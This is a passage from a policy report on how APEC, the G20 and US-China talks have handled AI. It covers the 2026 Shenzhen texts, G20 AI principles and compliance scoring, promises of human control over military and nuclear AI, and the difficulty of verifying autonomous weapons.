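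The next day, Chen Xu said that members had reached an important consensus on AI and had discussed for the first time the role of data in AI's growth, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. He also told reporters that AI should not belong exclusively to any one group or country. The United States had released its rule on overseas data centres the day before.

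Beijing had hoped to settle the leaders' text by the evening of 17 November. The night before the leaders adopted it, Taiwan's delegation said that many members still disagreed, mainly over concepts, names and terms, including "AI" and "SI", according to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). The delegation warned against reading the disputes simply as a US–China contest, and added that APEC talks can run to the last minute every year.

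The leaders adopted two texts on 19 November that touch on AI. The main one was the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook*, and the other was a statement on "Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity". The statement probably developed from the Chinese proposal, with "AI" dropped from the title and "well-being" replaced by "employment and prosperity". It contains nothing on unsafe development.

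The jobs statement also avoids the term "AI", except when it gives the title of the Gyeongju Initiative. In 2025 the leaders wrote about workers' "varying levels of digital and AI literacy and foundational AI knowledge". The matching passage in APEC (2026) refers to "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge". The statement's opening paragraph closely follows the Initiative's, with the same substitution. In both Shenzhen texts the leaders use "digital and emerging technologies" where they would earlier have used "AI".

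The likely reason is Trump's September order on the name "Super Intelligence". American delegates could hardly sign a new document that repeatedly used "AI", and the other members had no reason to adopt the new name. The Initiative kept "AI" in its title because the leaders had adopted the Initiative before the order. No government has confirmed this explanation, but it fits the wording and the Taiwanese account.

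The table sets out what remained at each stage.

| Text | Adopted by | Verbs used about AI | What it names as a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Initiative, Gyeongju, November 2025 | Leaders | "encourage", "promote", "support", "facilitate" | "challenges" in the digital landscape |
| Chengdu Statement, 23 July 2026 | Digital ministers | "encourage", "note", "acknowledge" | "deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies" |
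| Shenzhen Outlook, 19 November 2026 | Leaders | "commend" | "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes" |
| Jobs statement, 19 November 2026 | Leaders | "commend" | None |

The Outlook (APEC, 2026) uses a weaker verb for AI than at Gyeongju. The leaders "commend APEC's efforts to advance discussions" on digital and emerging technologies, including the AI Initiative. They praise work that officials had already done and give them no new task on AI by name. They use stronger verbs for other subjects, such as "endorse" for a new plan for transport and trade links. The leaders also promise to "support human-centric innovation, responsible approaches" and the spread of digital and emerging technologies, but they do not explain what a responsible approach would be. Their text omits the ministers' paragraph on open source.

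The jobs statement creates a little more work, mostly training and job-matching. According to Xinhua's Chinese text of the statement, APEC's human resources working group will carry it out with other groups, and officials will report on it each year.

One sentence differs between languages. In the English Outlook, the leaders warn of misuse of "digital and emerging technologies", and TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* quotes the same words. In the Chinese version, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), they warn of misuse of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies, as they did in Chengdu. The Russian broadcaster Vesti also quoted it that way. Elsewhere, the Chinese version makes the same substitution as the English. The simplest explanation is that the translators worked from an earlier draft and missed one late change, though Beijing may have preferred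 to keep the mention of artificial intelligence for readers at home. The practical difference is small, because in every version the leaders only "encourage" members to address the problem.

### From "Declaration" to "Outlook"

APEC leaders normally call their joint text a declaration, but they called the Shenzhen text an "Outlook". Six days before they published it, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was still hoping for an "APEC Shenzhen Leaders' Declaration", as quoted in Global Times' *China, other APEC economies reach nearly 50 economic, trade outcomes* (2026).

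A source told Reuters that the host had decided on the change. In UDN's *APEC深圳峰會閉幕 會議提出「深圳展望」* (2026), a member of Taiwan's delegation said that the idea came from China and that members had differing views on it. Chinese officials did not explain the change. The new title may have been meant to present a thin text as a vision of the future, or the softer word may have made it easier for some members to agree. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

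Xinhua first reported that the leaders had adopted a declaration. Lianhe Zaobao's *APEC联合宣言一改惯例改称《展望》 重申维护供应链韧性* (2026) reports that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found that APEC's website had listed the Outlook among past declarations and then removed it. APEC's website (2026) has since titled the page "2026 APEC Leaders' Declaration". APEC's texts are non-binding under any title.

As host, China controlled the declaration's title but may not have gotten the contents it wanted. Observers had expected it to push free trade and AI regulation above all, according to the Chilean broadcaster Cooperativa. The leaders left out the WTO for the second year running, as Jiji Press' *APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration for 2nd Straight Year* reported, and on AI they offered praise. China did avoid a repeat of 2018, when the leaders failed to agree on any common text.

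Chinese officials described the result more favorably. Foreign minister Wang Yi presented the Outlook as the most consequential achievement in APEC's history, according to The Standard's *Chinese Foreign Minister hails 'Shenzhen Outlook' as milestone as APEC summit concludes* (2026). The commerce ministry counted nearly 50 economic and trade outcomes for the year, 25 of them in a digital category that includes AI, electronic commerce and digital trade documents. The ministry chose what to count, and its total does not show how many of the 25 concern AI itself.

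### Xi's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also tried to create its own AI institution. Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in his closing remarks at Gyeongju (Business Recorder, 2025). China had first proposed it that July, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026).

APEC members did not take up Beijing's proposal for a world AI organisation in the AI Initiative, which they adopted at the same summit. The leaders wrote that the Initiative "complements" the work of "appropriate specialized international organizations", without naming any. The only new body they acknowledged by name was Korea's AI centre. They also mentioned "similar initiatives and efforts of other economies", which Beijing could take to include its proposal, but this is far from support for it.

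China went ahead with the World AI Cooperation Organization outside APEC. On 16 July 2026, a week before the Chengdu ministers' meeting, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The founders include at least three APEC members (China, Russia and Indonesia) and non-members such as Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan.

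The new organisation's stated purpose is global governance of AI, which Washington rejects. Its founders want to promote international cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called the body a "natural development" of a governance plan Xi announced in 2023, and argued that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern the technology.

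Neither the Chengdu ministers nor the leaders in Shenzhen mentioned the World AI Cooperation Organization, although China chaired both meetings. Their silence is the clearest answer APEC has given to Xi's proposal. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the founding agreement as a treaty. Treaties that create organisations normally need ratification before they take effect, and a new body then needs staff and money. Even then, it will be a forum for the governments that joined it, and it cannot get Washington and Beijing to accept the same wording, as the Gyeongju Initiative did.

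### Does the shared text matter?

There is a reasonable case for weak agreements of this sort. *APEC不签条约* ("APEC signs no treaties"), by a Chinese columnist writing as 听风译码 (2026), argues that APEC has lasted 37 years because it cannot force anyone to do anything. The columnist compares it to a group chat among the owners of flats in one building, where nobody can fine a neighbour, but if someone blocks the stairwell, everyone knows by the next day. The columnist measures APEC's success by how quickly goods move, such as the 25 hours it takes cherries to travel from a tree in Chile to Shanghai.

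That reasoning is weaker for AI than for trade in cherries. An importer notices when a customs office is slow, but other APEC members cannot see how a Chinese or American laboratory tests its models. The Gyeongju Initiative does not require members to check one another, because its reviews are voluntary and each member reviews itself.

APEC's membership gives it an advantage over most alternatives. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, belongs to APEC but not to the G20. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, four of the five countries singled out in November's American rule on data centres, are also members. APEC would therefore be a sensible place for governments to discuss the effects of chip controls with those affected. The closest the leaders came to doing so in Shenzhen was a sentence recognising "the importance of transparency of measures that may affect trade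 or disrupt supply chains". The sentence could apply to both American chip rules and Chinese rare earth licences, but does not mention either.

The other view, which the record on AI supports, is that APEC is mainly useful for getting the two presidents into the same city. The presidents' understandings at Woodside and Lima, and the one Bessent reported from Shenzhen, came during APEC weeks, but no APEC text on AI includes them. Cooperativa observed that attention in Shenzhen was more on the meeting between Xi, Trump and Putin than on the summit itself.

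Trump's behaviour also suggests that the US government places little value on the common text. He skipped the leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, but his government still accepted the Initiative. The Daily Jagran quoted him telling the other leaders in Shenzhen that super intelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States would not allow anyone to "control or stifle" it, though nothing in the Outlook could do either.

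The second view explains more of what has happened so far, but the Initiative still has some value. Its yearly review runs until 2030, past the end of Trump's term, and does not depend on whether the presidents are talking to each other. The Geneva talks had no such timetable and lapsed after one meeting. Vietnam, which hosts APEC in 2027, could use the review to ask members for something more specific, such as how they detect scams that use AI. US and Chinese ministers have already expressed "deep concern" about scams, and cooperating against them would not require either government to disclose how its best models work.

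## What has the G20 done about AI?

The G20 adopted principles for artificial intelligence in 2019, six years before APEC adopted its AI Initiative. G20 leaders have reaffirmed the principles several times and added passages on governance, jobs and help for poorer countries. Donald Trump's first administration accepted the principles, but his second boycotted the 2025 summit, where most other members reaffirmed them. The United States now holds the presidency and wants the G20's discussions to focus more on using AI than on governing it.

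### The Osaka principles

The G20's AI principles come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that compares policies and sets standards. Its ministers adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on 22 May 2019. G20 trade and digital ministers attached principles drawn from it to their statement on 9 June. At the Osaka summit three weeks later, the leaders of the G20 (2019) committed to a "human-centered approach to AI" and welcomed the principles, which they described as non-binding.

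Five principles concern "AI actors", the people and organisations that play an active part in developing or running an AI system:

- They should use AI for the benefit of people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality.
- They should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards "such as capacity for human determination".
- They should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and let those it harms challenge the outcome.
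- They should make systems that work safely even under foreseeable misuse, and keep track of data and decisions so that someone can investigate a failure.
- They should be accountable for all of this.

Another five recommendations are for governments and cover research, digital infrastructure, regulation, worker training and international cooperation. The G20 (2019) "supports" the principles for AI actors but only "takes note of" the recommendations for governments, so its members gave weaker backing to the guidance that applies to them.

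China's assent mattered because China is not an OECD member. In 2019 eight of the G20's 19 countries were outside the OECD, including India, Brazil, Russia and Indonesia. After these countries welcomed the principles, it was harder to dismiss the text as the rules of a rich countries' club, and other governments could quote its provisions on safe AI to Beijing. Beijing probably found the line on democratic values easy to accept, since it calls its own system a democracy and nobody was assigned to check compliance.

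The US government welcomed the OECD recommendation at the time. Michael Kratsios, then a technology adviser to Trump, called it "a historic step", according to Project DISCO, a technology policy site. His praise is consistent with his 2026 opposition to global governance of AI, because voluntary principles need no global authority.

### New Delhi and Rio

The next few summits mostly built on the principles. Raina and Batra (2024) recount in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* that leaders acknowledged a collection of national policy examples at Riyadh in 2020. At Rome in 2021, leaders promised to apply the principles with small companies in mind.

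At the New Delhi summit in September 2023, G20 leaders listed AI issues that "must be addressed", including human rights, safety, bias and human oversight, but did not say who should address them. They promised both "further discussions on international governance for AI" and a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, so governments that wanted global rules and those that feared them could each find support in the text.

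At Rio in November 2024, the G20 leaders kept both phrases. They also recognised a role for the United Nations in AI cooperation "alongside other existing fora", well short of the central role Beijing wants for it. They reaffirmed an ethics text from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, called for help to developing countries, and welcomed a plan by labour ministers to write guidelines for AI at work. They looked forward to a high-level initiative or task force on AI under the next host, South Africa.

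In Lima, two days before the Rio summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Rio passage on AI does not mention nuclear weapons or armed forces. Its closest phrase is "appropriate human oversight", one item in a long list that mainly concerns civilian AI.

### The Johannesburg boycott

The United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit of 22–23 November 2025. Its complaints were about South Africa and subjects such as climate change, diversity and aid. Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio later accused the South African government of obstructing negotiations and disclosing confidential information. The article reports no US complaints about AI.

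South Africa went ahead with a declaration anyway. Reuters' *G20 declaration in defiance of US marks rare victory for multilateralism* (2025) reported that all members except the United States and Argentina backed it. PTI's *G20 Summit 2025* (2025) reported that the leaders present adopted it by consensus despite American attempts to stop them.

The AI passage of the G20 leaders' declaration (2025) reaffirms the 2019 principles, repeats most of the Rio list of issues, and again recognises the UN's role. It drops "international governance for AI", the phrase furthest from American policy, and "pro-innovation", the phrase closest to it, so the cuts do not look like a concession to either side. The drafters may have wanted a shorter passage, since it also recalls the New Delhi and Rio declarations.

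The new material was about Africa. The leaders welcomed an "AI for Africa" initiative and encouraged better access to computing power, training and representative data on the continent. They also encouraged "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities", meaning systems that African countries control. Contributions of money and technology would be voluntary.

The boycott weakened the declaration as a joint statement. At New Delhi, the leaders had promised to keep working by consensus, "with all members participating on an equal footing in all its events", but South Africa adopted a text over the objections of the United States, the G20's most powerful member. Polity's *On paper it was Africa's G20* (2025) calls Washington's later exclusion of South Africa an unprecedented breach of protocol, because members should decide on membership by consensus.

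Brazil or India can therefore quote the Johannesburg passage on AI to China, which backed it, but not to the United States, which did not. Rio remains the last summit at which every member accepted the leaders' text on AI, and Biden accepted it for the United States. Other members have a stronger case for holding Trump's government to the 2019 principles, because he was president when the leaders welcomed them.

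### Do members keep G20 promises?

Since 2009, the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto has studied whether G20 members keep their summit commitments. For each summit, it counts the leaders' commitments and picks a few to score. It looks for public evidence of what each member did before the next summit, and gives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or unfinished work, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what was promised. It converts the average score, S, into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1).

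For example, the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur 2025) gave the United States +1 on two promises, 0 on three and −1 on eight. The total of −6 over 13 promises is an average of −0.46, which converts to 27 percent, the lowest score of any member. China scored 77 percent and the average was 70. A member that started work on every promise and finished none would score 50 percent, so an average of 70 does not mean that members kept seven promises in ten.

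The group has scored at least three promises on AI or closely related matters:

| Promise | Requirement for full marks | Average | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome 2021: carry out the AI principles, with small firms in mind | Strong action in all five areas recommended to governments, some of it for small firms | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| New Delhi 2023: promote cooperation on AI and discussion of its international governance | Some action on each | 100% | 100% | 100% |
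| Rio 2024: work with digital platforms and others on transparency | Strong action in meetings with both | 79% | 50% | 100% |

The perfect score for New Delhi means very little, because under the group's guidelines a government could comply by verbally affirming the promise. Raina and Batra also credited Argentina with a March 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on AI. The UN's members adopted that resolution by consensus, so by the same standard most countries outside the G20 had complied too.

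The Rome test was much harder. The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) counts concrete steps backed by money, laws or institutions as strong action, but not joining in talks. A partner team at a Russian state academy in Moscow scored members on this promise. The United States and China both got full marks, but nine of the 20 members, including Russia, complied only partially, and South Africa failed.

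Even that score does not show that the promise caused the action. The evidence for Argentina starts with technology grants dated 1 November 2021, the day after the Rome summit ended, so officials must have planned them earlier. The United States and China were spending heavily on AI for their own reasons. The analysts do not compare members with similar countries that made no promise, as they would have to do to measure a promise's effect.

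The analysts also choose which promises to score. They want a mix that covers the agenda and reflects the host's priorities, and they pick only promises whose results they can measure within a year. They scored 13 of the 174 commitments from Rio, none of them on AI. A government can therefore ignore most of what it promised on AI without affecting its score.

Compliance scores can change considerably between interim and final reports. In the G20 Research Group's interim report on the platform promise, the average score was 55 percent, with the United States rated as failing to comply and China as partly complying. In the final report, Wu and Kaur raised both countries' scores by one level. Either the governments had done more by then or the analysts had found more evidence.

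*G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton 2026) puts average compliance from 2008 to 2024 at 71 percent across all subjects and 75 percent on digital ones. Kirton, who directs the Toronto group, also lists artificial intelligence among the features associated with higher compliance on digital promises. This is probably because the AI promises require so little.

The US score after Rio shows how much compliance depends on who is in office. Trump was president for most of the scoring period, and his government failed on subjects such as biodiversity, health systems and gender equality. The G20 Research Group also expects members to do little to keep their Johannesburg promises. It counted 195, more than the usual 171, but most only continue what members were already doing, and very few require them to report on progress.

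### The American presidency of 2026

The US presidency's four G20 working groups for 2026 cover growth and deregulation, energy, trade, and innovation. The innovation group covers AI, along with other new technologies and workers' skills, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The South African task force had combined AI with data governance and sustainable development. The American agenda focuses on adopting AI, training people for it, and keeping differences in national rules from holding companies back.

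The Treasury has a large part in this, as it does in the AI talks with China, because Scott Bessent was drafting the summit programme. He complained that the G20 had grown into "basically the G100" (TRT World, *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit*).

Other members had also wanted a shorter agenda. The Citizen's *G20@20 report* describes a review under South Africa's presidency in which members blamed the G20's declining effectiveness on its broad agenda and poor continuity between hosts. They suggested merging, pausing or shelving some working groups. The review kept the digital economy on its list of priorities, so AI would have a place even on a shorter agenda. Kirton's figures are a reason for caution about cuts, because members have tended to comply better on subjects where they made more promises, though his data include several exceptions.

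G20 members disagree about which parts of AI to discuss. Trump rejected global schemes for controlling the technology in his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, and again at APEC. According to NDTV Profit, India plans to argue for open-source models and for access to computing power in poorer countries, while the European Union has stricter rules than Washington wants. A text on AI and productivity could satisfy all of them. The United States agreed at New Delhi and Rio to discuss international governance of AI, but renewing that promise would contradict Trump's stated position.

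The foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta on 30–31 October ended with a chair's statement that Washington wrote alone, a poor sign for any joint text. *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, in The Rio Times, quotes Rubio as saying it was "very difficult to agree on a common line" because participants in current wars were at the table. The paper had not seen the full statement, but its list of the subjects covered includes supply chains, energy security, factory overcapacity and civil nuclear technology, and not AI.

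Membership was in dispute there too. Poland attended as a guest, and Washington has proposed making it a full member. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the invitation broke diplomatic rules.

### What to expect in Miami

The State Department says the leaders will address economic growth and security when they meet at Doral on 14–15 December, according to 1news.az's *U.S. State Department names topics of G20 leaders' summit in Miami*. Trump says Xi will attend. Vladimir Putin is invited but has not attended a G20 summit in person since Osaka, and WLRN still described his attendance as uncertain on 23 November.

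Relations with Brazil are another difficulty. Its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, recently won re-election, but Trump had not recognised the result by late November. Lula's defeated opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, has taken refuge in Miami. Brazil and South Africa hosted the summits that produced the two most recent AI texts and have the most reason to defend that wording, but Brazil will be in a weak position to do so and South Africa will be absent.

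In early November it was still unclear what the leaders would try to sign. If they agree on a declaration, the key question is whether it reaffirms the 2019 principles. Washington's switch to the term "Super Intelligence" need not prevent this, because APEC's Shenzhen texts still cited the AI Initiative by its title. Leaving the principles out would be a deliberate step, since the G20 reaffirmed them at New Delhi, Rio and Johannesburg. If Miami ends with a chair's statement, as Atlanta did, the other members will not have agreed either to keep the principles or to drop them.

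### The G20 compared with APEC

The G20 includes members that APEC does not, among them the European Union, Britain, India, Brazil and the African Union. The EU has binding AI rules, which American and Chinese companies must follow to sell there. African and Latin American governments mainly want access to the technology, and the G20 has addressed this more directly than APEC. But the G20 does not include Taiwan or three of the five countries named in the American rule on overseas data centres.

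Another advantage of the G20 is that its finance track can give technical work to bodies with permanent staff, such as the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. At New Delhi, the leaders welcomed the board's work on a shared vocabulary for cyber incidents and a common format for reporting them, and asked it for an action plan with timelines. The US–China channel for AI incidents still needs similar work. The finance section of the Johannesburg declaration already has a sentence on the benefits and risks of AI for banks and markets, so finance ministers could start with AI failures in that sector without discussing weapons or the most powerful models.

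Continuity is a weakness of the G20 because its agenda depends heavily on the host. South Africa's 2025 task force was part of its presidency's programme, which Washington replaced within weeks. APEC's leaders, by contrast, agreed to review their Initiative every year until 2030.

The G20 also has no mandate on military AI, and none of its main passages on AI mentions armed forces. However, its membership suits the subject better than APEC's. The G20 includes all five nuclear powers recognised by the non-proliferation treaty, as well as India, which also has nuclear weapons. Only three of these six countries are in APEC. The G20 could therefore be a place to take up Sun Chenghao's idea of widening the Lima understanding.

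The G20 has also adopted a US–China commitment before. At Antalya in 2015, its leaders adopted the two countries' pledge on commercial hacking. Nuclear commitments would still be unusual for the G20. Kirton counts 3,656 G20 commitments from 2008 to 2024, of which two were on non-proliferation and five on regional security. Adding a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons would require every member's consent, and Russia has reportedly resisted such language before.

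## Can the promises on human control and AI incidents be checked?

Washington and Beijing could partly check the promise of a channel for AI incidents, because each would know whether the other answered. Neither can yet check whether the other's armed forces keep people in control of AI. The table lists the AI promises that leaders have made or that officials have reported on their behalf. Few of them name a responsible body or set a date.

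| Meeting | Promise | Written or spoken | Same words on both sides | Responsible body | Deadline | Known follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka G20, June 2019 | Welcome principles for human-centred AI | Written | Yes, joint text | None | None | Leaders reaffirmed them in 2023, 2024 and 2025 |
| Rome G20, October 2021 | Apply the principles, with small firms in mind | Written | Yes, joint text | None | None | Toronto's analysts put compliance at 73% |
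| New Delhi G20, September 2023 | Discuss international governance of AI | Written | Yes, joint text | None | None | Leaders repeated it at Rio and dropped it at Johannesburg |
| Woodside, November 2023 | Hold government talks on AI | Written, two readouts | No, only Washington mentioned risk | None | None | One meeting, Geneva, May 2024 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, two readouts | Yes, except the opening verb | None | None | No known joint work |
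| Lima, November 2024 | Cooperate more and promote "AI for good for all" | Written, two readouts | Nearly | None | None | None known |
| Rio G20, November 2024 | Look forward to an AI task force or similar initiative | Written | Yes, joint text | Next presidency, South Africa | 2025 | South Africa formed a task force, and Washington then replaced the programme |
| Gyeongju APEC, November 2025 | AI Initiative, with voluntary reviews and training | Written | Yes, joint text | Two committees of officials | Yearly reviews, the last in 2030 | Leaders commended it in Shenzhen |
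| Johannesburg G20, November 2025 | Support AI in Africa | Written | Joint text without the United States and Argentina | None | None | None known |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Start a government dialogue on AI | Spoken, by officials | No | None | None | AI talks in New York in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | Hold an AI dialogue | Written, two lists | Yes, except "SI" for "AI" | None named, though Scott Bessent and He Lifeng have led the talks | Next exchange in November | Unclear whether it took place |
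| Washington, September 2026 | Open a channel for AI incidents | Written, two lists | Yes, except "SI" for "AI" | None named | None | Details still open on 19 November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Keep people involved in military decisions | Spoken, by Bessent | No | None | None | None known |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Agree "joint guardrails" | Spoken, by Donald Trump | No | None | None | None known |
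| Shenzhen APEC, November 2026 | Address misuse of digital and emerging technologies | Written | Joint text, but the Chinese version names AI | None | None | None known |

The APEC Initiative is the only promise still open that has both a responsible body and a schedule, and it covers the least sensitive subjects. The Rio promise of a task force also had both, but it ended with South Africa's presidency. The two promises about armed forces have no responsible body and no schedule.

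### What could "a human involved" mean?

Bessent gave three versions of the Shenzhen understanding, all requiring that a person be "involved". Washington has not explained how much involvement would be enough, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

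Every step towards a nuclear launch raises the same doubt about whether a person has real control or is only present while software does the work.

| Step | A person in control | A person merely involved |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officers compare satellite and radar reports and can call an alarm false | An officer forwards the software's alert |
| Assessment | Analysts work out who is attacking and with what | An officer reads out a probability that the software has calculated |
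| Options | Planners draft several responses, including waiting | Staff present the strike that the software ranks highest |
| Decision | The leader has time, advice and alternatives | The leader approves the recommended strike with a minute left |
| Order | Two people check the codes | Software checks the codes while a person watches |
| Launch | Crews must act, and can refuse | Crews watch an automatic sequence that they can only stop |

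The Lima sentence applies only to the decision, and even the hurried approval in the table would satisfy it.

A hypothetical example shows how little human approval may add. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days, and the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 100,000. False alarms then outnumber real ones by 100 to one. An officer who forwards every alarm is "involved" but leaves that ratio unchanged. An equally involved officer who checks a separate radar, rejecting 95 of every 100 false alarms and passing on all the real ones, cuts it to five to one.

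In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a satellite warning of five American missiles as a malfunction, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more. He could overrule the system because he had his own idea of what an attack would look like and enough time to check the warning against it.

Conventional war may leave even less time. If software proposes 120 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has 30 seconds for each. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

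### What each country's own rules require

Congress followed the 2022 American pledge on human control of nuclear weapons with a statement of policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. According to Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, under the statement AI should not compromise the operation of the weapons, the verification of messages from commanders, or the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. That covers more steps than the Lima sentence, but a statement of policy carries no penalty.

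A Senate committee went further in June 2026. Its draft of the next defence act would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would still allow AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. It was not yet law in mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain, with Democrats about to take over both chambers.

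A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that Trump has not withdrawn from the Lima understanding "as far as we know". The doubt is understandable, because the two matching readouts contain no procedure for withdrawal, and a president could abandon the understanding without telling anyone.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012, and the latest version known to be in force is from January 2023. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and two weeks later Oliverio was still treating the 2023 text as the rule.

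The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. "Judgment" is a looser word than "control", which the Lima sentence uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that it means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it, and that the appropriate level can vary by weapon and situation. The United States therefore does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves once a person has switched them on.

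Such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three before the armed forces receive it. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. It therefore seems to exclude software that recommends targets to a pilot and AI agents that break into computer networks, although both could matter a great deal in a crisis with China.

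American military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy for AI. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance to cover future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance also states that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". Describing current practice, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

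In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, it is not expected to exist for another year. The plans do not break the Lima understanding, which concerns nuclear weapons, but they fit badly with the strictest of Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen pledge.

The Chinese military has no public counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, Beijing called on states to keep weapons under human control and ensure that people could suspend them at any time. In UN talks, it has described the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable by five features: they are lethal, run without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to do things that people did not expect. A drone that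 picks its own targets lacks one of these features if an officer can recall it.

Beijing also promises never to use nuclear weapons first. A government that intends to fire only after an attack has landed can wait for confirmation. But the Pentagon believes China is building the ability to launch as soon as it detects incoming missiles. If so, Chinese leaders would have less time to decide and more reason to rely on automated warning.

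### Why inspectors cannot count software

Under the INF treaty, inspectors could watch a factory gate and see each missile destroyed, because missiles have a size and a location and have to be made in a factory. Software is harder to inspect this way because an army can copy it in seconds and store it anywhere.

The same drone may wait for an officer's approval in one mode and attack by itself in another, and its owner could change the setting after an inspection. To be sure of the setting, an inspector would have to read the drone's code and training data, which would also reveal how to deceive the weapon. Neither government is likely to open its nuclear command software to inspection, since a flaw found there could leave it unable to retaliate.

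Deciding what to inspect would be hard too. Countries have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that American definitions also need an update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers treating the whole "kill chain", the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That may describe modern war better, but inspectors would then have to examine a network instead of a single object.

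Partial checks are possible. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed one in 2013. Each army would record every attack, including what the operator saw and when they approved it. The army would compute the record's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the record, and deposit only the hash with an international body. If another government later challenged an attack, the army would hand over the record, and the body could confirm that nobody had edited it since the hash was deposited.

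The hash protects secrets because nobody can reconstruct the record from it. But an army could leave an illegal attack out of the archive, and a genuine record of an officer pressing a button does not show that the officer thought about the decision. The Senate draft would at least create records to check, by requiring weapons to record their target selection and setting up a repository of failures and near misses.

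The two governments could also inspect the human part of each other's systems. Each could show the other a physical step in its launch procedure, such as a key that a person has to turn, without showing the software around it. They could invite each other to watch exercises, as the 2014 memorandum on military activities already allows, and exchange the manuals that tell officers when to distrust a machine. A government could fake any of these, but frequent visits would make this harder to keep up.

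Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Modest exchanges like these are therefore the more realistic aim.

### The record of crisis lines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line the following June. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, and each side wrote in its own language to avoid hasty translation. Operators tested the line every hour.

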